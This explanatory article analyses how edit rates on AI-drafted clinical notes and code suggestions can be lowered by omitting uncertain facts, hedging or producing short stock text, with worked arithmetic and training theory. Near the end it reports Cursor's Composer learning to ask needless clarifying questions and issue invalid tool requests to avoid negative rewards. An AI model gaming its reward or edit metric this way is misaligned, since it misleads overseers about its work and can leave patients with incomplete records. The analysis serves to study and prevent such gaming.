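# How omission, hedging and templated brevity lower edit rates on AI drafts

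## How edits to AI drafts are counted

AI systems now write the first version of many documents that a professional has to check and sign. In clinics, software called an ambient scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts the visit note. Other systems draft contracts, court filings, or replies to patients' messages on hospital portals. A reviewer (the doctor, nurse or lawyer responsible for the document) reads the draft, makes any changes, and signs or sends the result. The edit rate is either how much of a draft the reviewer changes or the share of drafts the reviewer changes at all.

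Hospitals and vendors often take a low edit rate as a sign of a good draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had resident physicians revise summaries of hospital stays, some written by an AI system and some by physicians, without telling them which was which. The residents changed 31.5% of the average AI summary and 44.8% of the average physician summary, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the AI summaries were better. Senior physicians then rated the revised versions and found that the AI summaries, despite having drawn fewer edits, were more complete but also somewhat more likely to contain invented or erroneous entries.

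The edit count goes up when a reviewer strikes out a wrong sentence, but a missing sentence adds to it only if the reviewer types it in. A draft can therefore get few edits because it is good, or because it leaves out uncertain content, words it vaguely, or stays short and generic.

### From the visit to the signed note

Oberst, Liang and Lipton, in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, describe the usual path of a clinical note at Abridge, a company that sells ambient scribes. A speech recognition system transcribes the audio of the visit, and a second system drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician edits and verifies the draft, then signs it into the patient's electronic record.

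The transcript here is the source record, the material the draft should be based on. For other documents, the source record may be a patient's chart, a message thread or a case file. Software counts edits only at the last step, by comparing the draft with the signed note. It does not check either text against the source record. If the draft omits a fact from the conversation and the clinician does not add it, the fact is missing from both texts and the software finds no difference.

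Word error rate, a measure used to test speech recognition, uses almost the same arithmetic but doesn't have this problem. Oberst and colleagues compare the machine's transcript with one that a human listener wrote. In their worked example, the machine missed three words and misheard one in a 24-word passage, which gives a word error rate of 4/24, or about 17%. The three missing words count in full because the human transcript contains them. An edit rate has no such independent reference, because it compares the draft with the version the reviewer signed.

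### One note, counted several ways

Take an invented visit. A woman tells her doctor that her left knee has hurt for three weeks, that she takes 400 mg of ibuprofen twice a day, and that she had one black stool last week. A black stool can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, which ibuprofen can cause. The doctor tells her to stop the drug and says that they will check a full blood count. The recording is poor at the moment when she mentions the stool. The scribe produces this draft:

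> Pleasant woman with left knee pain for three weeks. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg twice daily. No black stool last week. Stop ibuprofen.

The doctor signs this:

> Woman with left knee pain for three weeks. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg twice daily. One black stool last week. Stop ibuprofen. Check full blood count.

The doctor made one deletion ("Pleasant"), one substitution ("One" for "No") and four insertions ("Check full blood count"). Edit distance is the smallest number of such changes that turns the draft into the final text, which is six in this case. It can also count characters instead of words, as in the study by Small and colleagues. They divide the distance by the length of the longer text and call the result the percentage edited.

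One vendor measures edits to AI drafts by retained percentage, which is 1 minus the ratio of word-level edits to words in the final note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives this formula for the figures the vendor supplied to the University of California, Davis.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words | 1 deletion + 1 substitution + 4 insertions | 6 |
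| Edit distance in characters, ignoring case | 9 deletions + 1 substitution + 25 insertions | 35 |
| Percentage edited | 35 / 145 characters | 24% |
| Retained percentage | 1 − 6/25 words | 76% |
| Share of draft words substituted | 1 / 22 words | 4.5% |

Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer text keeps the retained percentage from going negative. If the doctor had cut the whole draft down to "Stop ibuprofen", dividing the 20 deletions by the two remaining words would give a retained percentage of minus 900%.

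The last row of the table comes from another vendor, the scribe company DeepScribe. Its "Minimally-Edited Note Rate", described in *DeepScore* (Oleson, 2024), is the share of notes in which users substituted fewer than 10% of the words. The rate excludes insertions and deletions because, according to Oleson, clinicians often add things nobody mentioned in the visit and delete relevant things for reasons of their own. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it also means that restoring an omission doesn't count against the draft. The invented note is missing a blood test, yet it passes with 4.5% of its words substituted. DeepScribe reported a rate of 95.0% over about 136,000 notes from the first half of 2024.

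How much editing a counting rule can miss depends on whether people mostly add or delete words. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026) counts the two separately and reports that doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI notes and deleted 2,274.

The share of drafts sent unchanged is measured over more than one note and can be calculated in two ways. Suppose the same doctor has ten visits that day with a draft available, starts from the draft in eight and types the other two notes from scratch. If the doctor signs two of the eight drafts without changing them, the share sent unchanged is 25% of the drafts used (2/8) or 20% of the drafts available (2/10). Taylor reports that physicians at Davis left 14.9% of AI notes unedited.

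Draft utilization is the share of drafts that the reviewer starts from, 8/10 or 80% here. Garcia, Ma and colleagues measured it at Stanford in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) by dividing clicks on a "start with draft" button by the number of replies for which a draft was available. The mean across clinicians was 20%. The click comes before any editing, so a nurse who opens the draft, deletes all of it and writes a new message still counts as having used it.

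None of these measures weights edits by importance. Changing "No" to "One" counts as one word, the same as deleting "Pleasant", even though the first edit reverses a finding that could point to a bleeding stomach and the second changes nothing important. Some newer measures that have a language model do the editing also weight all edits equally. For example, *From Model-centered to Human-Centered* (Ma, Qing and colleagues, 2024) scores a text by the number of revisions a model proposes for it.

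### Omission, commission, precision and coverage

A reader has to check the invented draft against the source record to identify its errors. The visit established five facts that the note needs: the knee pain, the ibuprofen, the black stool, the instruction to stop the drug, and the blood count. The missing blood count is an omission, meaning information that the source record establishes and the document needs but lacks. "No black stool last week" is a commission, meaning a statement in the document that is wrong, invented or altered.

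Precision is the share of the draft's content that belongs in the final document. If each sentence counts as one statement, three of the draft's four statements are right, so its precision is 75%. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of needed content that the draft contains. The draft has three of the five needed facts, so its coverage is 60%. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) makes a similar distinction between correctness and completeness.

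Definitions vary in the details. DeepScribe's version of coverage, as Oleson describes it, subtracts only missing facts and counts wrong facts under precision. By that rule the black stool counts as captured and coverage rises to 80%. The survey at Davis asked physicians whether the draft left out anything they would have included if they had written the note themselves. This judges omissions by the physician's own habits and memory, whereas a comparison with the transcript would judge them by what people said in the room.

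### Three ways to draw fewer edits

The sentence about the stool needed an edit because it was definite and wrong. When the patient's words are unclear, a drafting system can instead leave the detail out or hedge it.

It can leave the fact out:

> Pleasant woman with left knee pain for three weeks. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg twice daily. Stop ibuprofen.

It can hedge, with wording so qualified or vague that it can hardly be wrong:

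> Pleasant woman with left knee pain for three weeks. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg twice daily. Possible digestive changes recently. Stop ibuprofen.

Or it can produce a short text made mostly of stock phrases that would fit many visits, which is templated brevity:

> Knee pain. Medications reviewed. Plan discussed with patient.

Suppose the doctor deletes "Pleasant" and adds the blood count as before, but does not notice that the draft omits the stool or describes it vaguely, and signs the stock text unchanged.

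| Draft | Words in draft | Needed facts it contains in full | Word edits | Retained percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the false statement | 22 | 3 of 5 | 6 | 76% |
| Fact left out | 17 | 3 of 5 | 5 | 75% |
| Vague phrase | 21 | 3 of 5 | 5 | 79% |
| Stock text | 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 100% |

Of the four drafts, only the original leads to a signed note that mentions the black stool, and it has the highest edit count. The retained percentage does not quite follow the edit count. Leaving the fact out removes an edit but also shortens the final note, and in a note this short the second effect is larger by one percentage point. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about the doctor. A doctor who notices the gap must type five words, while correcting the error would have taken one, so omission lowers the count only if reviewers miss enough of the gaps.

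Leaving the symptom out is arguably safer than writing "No black stool", which would have put a dangerous falsehood in the record if the doctor had missed it. The best draft would have marked the spot as unclear and asked the doctor to fill it in, but a draft like that calls for an edit every time.

Hedging also needs to be distinguished from honest doubt, because the clinical literature uses the word for both. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections for 536 terms that bear on certainty, such as "likely" and "maybe". In the passages that clinicians rewrote, 4,803 sections that had no such term gained at least one, and 3,135 lost all of theirs. Many of the additions probably repair drafts that had turned a suspicion into a diagnosis. The next doctor learns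 something exact about the state of the evidence from "likely due to diabetes", but almost nothing from "possible digestive changes recently", even though the patient was quite clear.

The two can be hard to separate in practice. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians, one of whom expected to make fewer corrections if drafts hedged by default. That is plausible, and hedging would improve drafts where the evidence is uncertain. But it could also reduce edits where the evidence is clear.

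"Strategy" here means a pattern in the drafts and its effect on the edit count, and doesn't imply intent. A system can develop this pattern in training, if developers use edits as a signal of what to produce, but it can also do so without training. For example, a product team might try two prompts on a thousand visits each, one of which includes the line "include only what was stated clearly". If that prompt's drafts draw fewer edits, the team keeps it, and mentions of black stools start to disappear from notes even though nobody decided to leave them out.

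Teams routinely choose among prompts. Small and colleagues, for example, spent six weeks testing and refining prompts for hospital summaries before settling on one. They describe physicians trying the outputs on their own recent patients and discussing them in groups, rather than comparing prompts by edit counts.

### Why organizations count edits anyway

The main appeal of edit data is that they take little extra work to collect. Reviewers already edit drafts as part of their job, so nobody has to fill in a form, and in principle the data exist for every document. Oberst and colleagues call this feedback "inherently scalable". Abridge collects it at every stage of a release and uses it as a signal for modelling, alongside star ratings and written comments. Before a release, it also runs blinded comparisons in which clinicians judge the old and new systems side by side.

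The alternative to collecting edit data automatically is to ask physicians to rate the notes. In the pilot at Davis, 31 physicians produced 7,545 AI-drafted notes in two months but rated the quality of only 356, under 5%, even though a rating took a median of 38 seconds and the project team kept sending reminders. The automatic data were also incomplete, because technical problems meant the vendor could supply note-level edit figures for only 960 notes.

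The count partly reflects the reviewer, since some edits express only taste or house style. One clinician in the interviews preferred the medical term "melena" to the scribe's "black stool". In the invented note, that change would add a substitution and a deletion, twice as many edits as correcting the false finding. Other clinicians shortened drafts they found too wordy or added detail for billing.

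This share is hard to estimate. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted the edits in 200 notes by hand. Changes of terminology appeared in 11.6% of the edited passages and changes of style or tone in 7.2%, making both much less common than changes to tests, symptoms and medications. But the researchers did not have the audio, so they could not tell whether a changed symptom corrected an error or reflected the doctor's preferred level of detail.

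Reviewers also differ widely in how much they edit. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician at Davis to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identifies 28 heavy editors, 13.5% of the clinicians, whose changes to everyday wording were about eight times as large as those of the moderate majority. If a few heavy editors stop using the scribe, a hospital's average edit rate falls even though the quality of the drafts hasn't changed.

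## When leaving something out costs fewer edits than including it

Whether an omission lowers the edit count depends on how often reviewers correct wrong statements and how often they add missing ones. A simple model illustrates the comparison with numbers. Its rates are assumed, not measured, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Stating a fact and leaving it out

Suppose a drafting system could put a fact in a note but may have got it wrong. If the draft states the fact, the reviewer makes an edit only when the statement is wrong and the reviewer notices. Averaged over many such drafts, the number of word edits is:

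> cost of stating = chance of error × catch rate × words to fix

The catch rate is the share of wrong statements in drafts that reviewers correct. If the draft leaves the fact out, the reviewer makes an edit only after noticing the gap and deciding to fill it:

> cost of leaving out = addition rate × words to add

The addition rate is the share of facts missing from drafts that reviewers put in.

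Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong facts (the catch rate) and add 15% of omitted facts (the addition rate), and either edit takes 12 words. A fact with a 40% chance of being wrong then leads to an average of 0.4 × 0.6 × 12 = 2.88 edited words if the draft states it and 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 if the draft leaves it out. For a fact with a 5% chance of being wrong, stating it leads to only 0.36 edited words, while omitting it still leads to 1.8. Omission reduces editing when the chance of error is above 25%, which is the addition rate divided by the catch rate. If the addition rate fell to 3%, this threshold would drop to 5%, and omission would reduce editing even for some facts that the system nearly always gets right.

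The number of words an edit takes also matters. In the knee visit, correcting the sentence about the stool takes one word and adding the missing fact takes five. At the same rates, even a statement certain to be wrong leads to an average of 0.6 edited words, compared with 0.75 if it is left out. Omission therefore reduces editing least when a reviewer can fix the error by changing a word or a digit, and most when the whole sentence must be deleted. If a hospital counts only the share of drafts changed at all, the number of words doesn't matter. The uncertain fact then leads to an edit in 24% of drafts that state it and 15% of drafts that omit it.

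The edit count says little about what the signed note ends up containing. For the fact with a 40% chance of error, the same assumptions give:

| What the draft does | Expected word edits | Signed notes with the right fact | With a wrong fact | With no fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States it | 2.88 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Leaves it out | 1.8 | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| States it, followed by "[confirm]" | 5.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

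Leaving the fact out of a hundred notes prevents 16 false statements but also removes the correct fact from 69. For some facts, that may be worthwhile. The last row applies if the marker prompts every reviewer to check the statement and correct any error. Deleting every marker and fixing every error takes more than three times as many edits as leaving the fact out.

### True statements that reviewers delete

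Reviewers also cut things that are true. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) lists types of edits based on clinicians' changes to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 visits. The clinical types include correcting errors and restoring omissions, but also condensation, or trimming the content. In the Davis pilot, according to Taylor, one draft recorded the patient's ability to use a computer, which the physician marked as irrelevant.

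The cost of stating a fact therefore needs a second term:

> chance the fact is right × deletion rate × words to delete

If a fact has a 5% chance of error and reviewers delete it 30% of the time when it is right, those deletions add 0.95 × 0.3 × 12 = 3.42 edits, for a total of 3.78. That is more than twice as many edits as leaving the fact out, even though the system is almost certainly right about it. Including the fact leads to fewer edits only if reviewers delete it less than about one time in eight when it is right. The real gap is probably wider, because reviewers who would have deleted a fact are unlikely to add it when it is missing.

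This is the right result for the patient's computer skills. But the edit count is the same when a hurried doctor cuts a sentence that the next doctor would have needed. Jeong and colleagues point out that condensation can reflect a clinician's personal style. If a vendor tunes one system on everybody's edits, the edits of a few doctors who like very short notes could lead it to omit content from the notes of doctors who don't.

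Additions are just as hard to interpret. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain added information that the scribe's inputs did not support, such as recent lab results. No draft could have included this information, so adding it takes about the same number of edits whether the draft is complete or full of gaps, and it doesn't change which strategy requires fewer edits. But a hospital can't estimate the addition rate by counting the words its doctors add, because many of those words do not restore anything the draft left out.

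### Vague wording

A vague statement is right at least as often as the precise statement it replaces. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) explains this with a device from logic that treats a claim as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which it is true. One of its examples is "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994". Any world in which this is true is also one in which Díaz was born in 1994, but not the other way round, so the year alone is the safer claim. Saying nothing is the extreme case, because it rules out no world.

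Jiang and colleagues turned this into a procedure. A small Llama model answered each question 100 times. Starting from the most common answer, the procedure added similar answers until the set covered a chosen share of the 100, and then GPT-4o wrote a claim that described the whole set. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, accuracy rose as the claims became broader. However, this result depends on the grading instructions, which they changed so that an answer would not lose credit for being less specific than the reference answer. Vague wording in a clinic's AI drafts similarly goes unpenalized when reviewers leave it unchanged.

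The procedure is meant to make claims only as vague as the model's doubt requires. A model trained on the procedure's output left the founding date of the United States unchanged, even when asked for high confidence, but reduced Díaz's birthday to a year. At a higher confidence level, it wrote that Díaz was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives the reader almost no information. A model without this training, when asked to be less specific, tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

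In a prescription, the equivalent is "take as directed". Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take a steroid at "40 mg daily for five days, then 20 mg for five days". "Take as directed" is correct whatever the doctor said. To make it specific, the doctor must replace two words and insert ten more, which is 12 edits. If nobody ever finds the vague wording wrong, then:

> cost of hedging = share of vague statements that reviewers make specific × words to make them specific

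Suppose the system has a 40% chance of getting the schedule wrong, and a wrong schedule takes 12 words to fix. Hedging then requires fewer word edits on average than stating the schedule, as long as reviewers fill in fewer than 24% of the hedged phrases. With a 5% chance of error, the limit is 3%. If the likely error is a single wrong number, which takes one word to fix, the limit is 2% even at a 40% chance of error.

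It is less clear whether hedging also leads to fewer edits than leaving the line out. A vague phrase can make an instruction look complete, so that the doctor moves on, or it can remind the doctor that a schedule belongs there. Clinicians do sometimes make vague wording more specific, and Jeong and colleagues list changes of specificity as another type of edit. A draft at Davis was instead too definite. It said "take for one month" when the physician had made continuing the drug conditional. The physician could object to that as an error. "Take as directed" would have been correct, but it would have referred the patient to directions that the note was supposed to record.

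### Short drafts

Templated brevity leaves out nearly everything at once. Suppose a note needs ten facts from a visit, each 12 words long. The system has a 40% chance of error on each of three facts and a 5% chance on each of the other seven. The catch rate is still 0.6, and nobody edits the stock phrases.

| Draft | Expected edits, addition rate 15% | Expected edits, addition rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
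| States all ten facts | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Leaves out the three uncertain facts | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Contains only stock phrases | 18.0 | 2.4 |

At an addition rate of 15%, selective omission leads to the fewest edits and the stock text to the most. The stock text leads to the fewest only when the addition rate falls below 3%, which is how often a reviewer corrects one of the safe facts (0.05 × 0.6). Templated brevity therefore works best only when reviewers add almost nothing, while leaving out doubtful details can reduce edits even when reviewers are fairly careful.

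Short drafts also have an advantage when edit rates are measured by the share of drafts accepted unchanged, because a single error can mean a draft needs editing. If each statement has an independent 95% chance of being right, a draft with ten statements has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argued in *When to Show a Suggestion?* that a system that maximizes acceptance of its code suggestions does better by showing code a line at a time, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole. To test this, they trained a model on programmers' past decisions to predict whether a suggestion would be accepted. They then took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used the model to pick the version most likely to be accepted. Every version was correct as far as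 it went, so the ideal choice was the full solution.

Given only the problem description, the model chose almost evenly across all lengths. Given the first lines of the solution as well, it chose a version from the shortest fifth for over 60 of the problems and a single token (a word or a piece of one) for at least 40. Mozannar and colleagues caution that the training data came only from GitHub's Copilot assistant, which may have shown mostly short suggestions.

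The same incentive exists wherever a score counts errors but not omissions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, note that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with fifty both have perfect precision, but the first is far easier to write. Fine-tuning a model on the most precise of ten sample answers to each question raised precision by 10.9 points but reduced the number of supported facts per answer by more than a quarter. Reinforcement learning with precision as the only reward, however, raised the number of supported facts from 23.5 to 30.0, though a judge preferred the original model's answers more than half the time.

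Some of the extra facts were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Padding an answer with safe facts can raise precision, just as brevity can. Counting edits discourages this padding only if reviewers delete it.

An empty answer can also score well. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, had GPT-6 Luna answer questions from documents it retrieved, then removed every claim whose match with those documents scored too low. At the strictest setting, only 17% of answers to a set of real search queries had any content left. Of those, 89% were fully supported, up from 65% of answers before filtering. But the researchers count empty answers as fully supported by convention, and including them raises the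 figure to about 98%. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar loss of content for two older models, where filtering to the same 95% target kept between 4% and 31% of claims. A blank note does worse on an edit count, because the doctor has to write all of it. Stock phrases avoid those edits because they look like a finished note.

### Dividing by the length of the final text

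Many reports give edits as a percentage, which changes the incentives again. Suppose a visit needs a 200-word note and the scribe writes only 100 words of it. If the reviewer changes 5 words and signs, the retained percentage is 1 − 5/100 = 95%. If the reviewer also adds the missing 100 words, there are 105 edits in a 200-word note, and the retained percentage is 47.5%. The same draft scores half as much when the reviewer completes it, even though the signed note is better.

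| Draft | Reviewer's edits | Words in final note | Retained percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, half the note missing | 5 changed | 100 | 95% |
| 100 words, half the note missing | 5 changed, 10 added | 110 | 86.4% |
| 100 words, half the note missing | 5 changed, 100 added | 200 | 47.5% |
| 200 words, complete | 10 changed | 200 | 95% |
| 200 words, half of it filler | 5 changed | 200 | 97.5% |

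In the first three rows, the reviewer keeps 95 of the draft's words, and the score is 95 divided by the final note's word count, so each word the reviewer adds lowers it. The first and fourth rows have the same score, so a manager who looks only at the score can't tell a complete note from one that was left incomplete.

The last row shows that dividing by length doesn't always favor short drafts. If the scribe adds 100 words of harmless filler and the reviewer leaves them in, the same five corrections make up a smaller share of the note, so the retained percentage rises while the raw edit count stays the same. A vendor that tunes its drafts to the retained percentage might therefore end up with long notes that leave out the doubtful details and pad the rest with safe, generic text.

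### Edit cost as a training objective

Developers can also train a model to minimize edits directly. In a test of this by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, a writing assistant drafts a text in each round and the user edits it. The goal is to minimize the total edit distance over all rounds. GPT-4 played the user and returned a draft unchanged if it fitted a style preference, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". It did not separately check for missing facts, so an incomplete summary in the right style could receive no edits.

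Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, gave this setup a mathematical theory. Let x be the context (the request and any source material), y the draft and y′ the edited text. The model that writes the drafts is π. Its objective is:

> c(x, y) = average edit distance between y and y′
>
> J(π) = average of c(x, y) over contexts x and the drafts y that π writes

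Training tries to make J small, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, π_ref. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. The best model under this objective, π\*, gives each draft a probability proportional to:

> π_ref(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y) / β)

The more editing a draft is expected to need, the less likely the model is to produce it. Nothing else in the objective depends on the source record, so completeness matters only if reviewers edit incomplete drafts or the starting model already tends to write complete drafts.

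Some of the proofs rest on an assumption about users, which is roughly that their edits lean toward the optimal text. With q(y′ | x, y) as the chance that a user turns y into y′, Misra and colleagues state it as a "balance equation":

> q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

The assumption requires that if π\* gives one text three times the probability of another, users change the worse text into the better one three times as often as the reverse. It also requires that users turn any draft into the single best text with at least some minimum probability, γ_min, that is above zero. Misra and colleagues expect edits to be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in their task.

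This assumption is questionable when doctors don't notice omissions. Let y be a note without the black stool and y′ the same note with it. The left side of the equation is then the rate at which doctors add the fact divided by the rate at which they delete it. If they add it 15% of the time and delete it 5% of the time, the ratio is 3 and π\* correctly ranks the complete note higher. If they add it only 2% of the time, the ratio is 0.4 and π\* ranks the incomplete note higher. The incomplete note also needs fewer edits. Because the fact is five words long, the incomplete note needs 0.1 edits on average and the complete one needs 0.25. The equation can still hold, but only if "optimal" means needing few edits. If π\* is supposed to represent the complete and accurate note, the equation is false for these doctors.

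Suppose, more simply, that doctors never add or delete the fact. Neither note is then edited, so the objective does not favor the complete one, and which one the model writes depends on the starting model's tendencies. The γ_min condition also fails, because doctors never edit one note into the other.

Rare additions are a problem even when the condition holds. In the theory, editing is guaranteed to close only a fraction γ_min of the gap between the model's drafts and the optimal text. If γ_min is 0.02, up to 98% of the gap may remain in the edited texts the model then learns from.

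Misra and colleagues simulated "strong" users, who edited for every item in a list of style preferences, and "weak" users, who edited for only some of them. The untrained model's summaries received about 0.94 edits per word of draft. Fine-tuning on strong users' edited texts cut this to 0.54, but fine-tuning on weak users' edited texts cut it only to 0.93. The difference was much smaller for emails (0.42 and 0.45). These users were language models with style preferences, so the results provide little direct evidence about missing facts.

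The final test always used strong users. If the model had learned to leave things out because weak users didn't correct the omissions, the strong users would still have edited its drafts in the test. In a hospital, however, the same hurried doctors who leave the gaps in the training data also produce the edit rate that the hospital uses to judge the system.

### When reviewers fill the gaps

Omission stops reducing edits when reviewers reliably add what is missing. If a fact takes the same number of words whether the draft states it or a reviewer adds it, and reviewers restore omissions at least as often as they catch errors, then leaving a fact out never leads to fewer edits than stating it, unless reviewers would have deleted it anyway. Training on these reviewers' edits should make drafts longer.

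Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit short AI summaries of hospital stays while consulting the summary a clinician had written for the same patient. Between 23% and 32% of the edit operations restored omissions. After one model, Qwen, was fine-tuned on these edits with unsupported additions filtered out, its average summary grew from 109 to 220 words and stayed largely faithful to the records. Without the filter, its accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale because it had learned to write claims the records did not support. However, the simulated reviewer could find omissions much more easily than a doctor signing a note, because it could compare the draft with a finished summary, while the doctor has only memory and the chart.

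The addition rate also varies from fact to fact. In the survey at Davis, physicians reported omissions ranging from a patient's use of supplements, which they rated a minor risk, to a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, which they gave the highest severity rating. But the survey asked them directly whether anything was missing, which may have prompted a search that a busy doctor would skip. A system tuned to draw few edits would learn to include the facts that doctors notice are missing, which may or may not be the clinically important ones.

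Leaving things out is often good editing. A summary of a two-week hospital stay has to drop most of what happened, and a scribe that recorded every remark would make the black stool hard to find. Rewarding coverage alone encourages this kind of clutter. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) finds that a response can score highly for coverage while containing a lot of low-quality content, and proposes training on the weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is low whenever either one is low. With equal weights, the original draft of the knee visit scores 67%, from a precision of 75% and a coverage of 60%. A draft that says only "Stop ibuprofen" has perfect precision but contains one of the five needed facts, so it scores 33%. Calculating either score requires a list of the needed facts, which edit data do not include.

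## What models learn from edits, acceptances and past replies

Developers can train a drafting model on reviewers' work in three ways. They can reward it for drafts that receive few edits, or for suggestions that users accept. They can train it to imitate texts that people edited or wrote themselves. Or they can train it to prefer the final version of each draft over the original. Misra and colleagues analyze all three in their theory of learning from edits.

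These methods treat an unnoticed omission differently. Suppose the scribe leaves the black stool out of the note on the knee visit and the doctor signs the draft unchanged. A reward for few edits gives this draft the best possible score. Imitation trains the model to copy the signed note, including the omission. Preference training provides no training signal in this case. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, which is impossible when the draft and the final version are identical.

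| What the doctor does | Reward for few edits | Imitation of the signed note | Preference for the signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing fact | Lowers the draft's score | Teaches the model to state the fact | Favors stating the fact |
| Doesn't notice a gap | Gives the best score | Teaches the model to omit the fact | Has no effect |
| Corrects a wrong fact | Lowers the draft's score | Teaches the correct version | Favors the correct version |
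| Deletes a true fact | Lowers the draft's score | Teaches the model to omit the fact | Favors omitting the fact |

The choice of training method matters most when the doctor catches a mistake. If the doctor changes "No black stool" to "One black stool", imitation and preference training both teach the model to report the stool. A reward for few edits only penalizes the model for the edit, and the model might have avoided that penalty by leaving the sentence out. Such a reward can therefore lead a model to omit more than its reviewers would, while imitation mostly teaches it the omissions that reviewers don't correct.

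### Rewarding accepted code suggestions

The clearest accounts of training on users' reactions come from programming tools. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained the model behind Tab to make fewer unwanted suggestions.

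They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40%, the expected reward is 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. At 10%, it is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing.

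The developers choose this threshold. In general, it equals the penalty for a rejection divided by the sum of that penalty and the reward for an acceptance. Doubling the penalty to 0.5 would raise it to 40%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to show more.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model seems mainly to have dropped suggestions that programmers would have rejected. But a one-word suggestion counts the same as a ten-line function in these figures, so they do not show whether the accepted suggestions became shorter.

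A developer who maximized the acceptance rate would get a more cautious model. Suppose there are 100 places to make a suggestion, and programmers would accept 60% of the suggestions in half of them and 30% in the other half. Showing all 100 gets 45 acceptances, a rate of 45%. Showing only the safer half raises the rate to 60% but loses 15 suggestions that programmers would have accepted. Under Tab's simplified reward, the model would show all 100, because even the less certain suggestions are above the 25% threshold.

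GitHub has published similar results for a rival feature in its Copilot assistant. A November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the version it replaced and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. By the same multiplication, programmers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total. This may still have been an improvement, since GitHub had designed an earlier release to address complaints that the tool showed too many suggestions.

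According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many simple, short suggestions. It now also measures how many characters programmers accept and keep. This is a total, unlike the retained percentage of a clinical note, so a suggestion that leaves out useful code scores lower even if the programmer doesn't notice the omission.

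An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning led to completions that were too long and had too many comments, so the company added penalties for unnecessary commentary. A hospital that counted how many draft words remained in signed notes would probably have the same problem with filler.

### Clarifying questions instead of risky edits

Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, reads files, runs commands and changes code at the user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In the paper, an "edit" is a change Composer makes to the user's code, not a user's correction of Composer's work.

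Part of the reward depended on these edits. Composer could be penalized for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Asking is good behavior when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses in which Composer edited code started to fall steeply. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the drop, and changed the reward function to stabilize the share. The company has not published either version of the function, so it is hard to tell how well the fix would work elsewhere.

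Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool requests. Cursor discarded training examples that contained one, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer began making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Edit data from hospitals can have a similar gap. If a hospital calculates edit rates only for drafts that doctors use, it leaves out the worst drafts, which doctors reject before typing the note from scratch. A similar solution would be to count each rejected draft as a failure.

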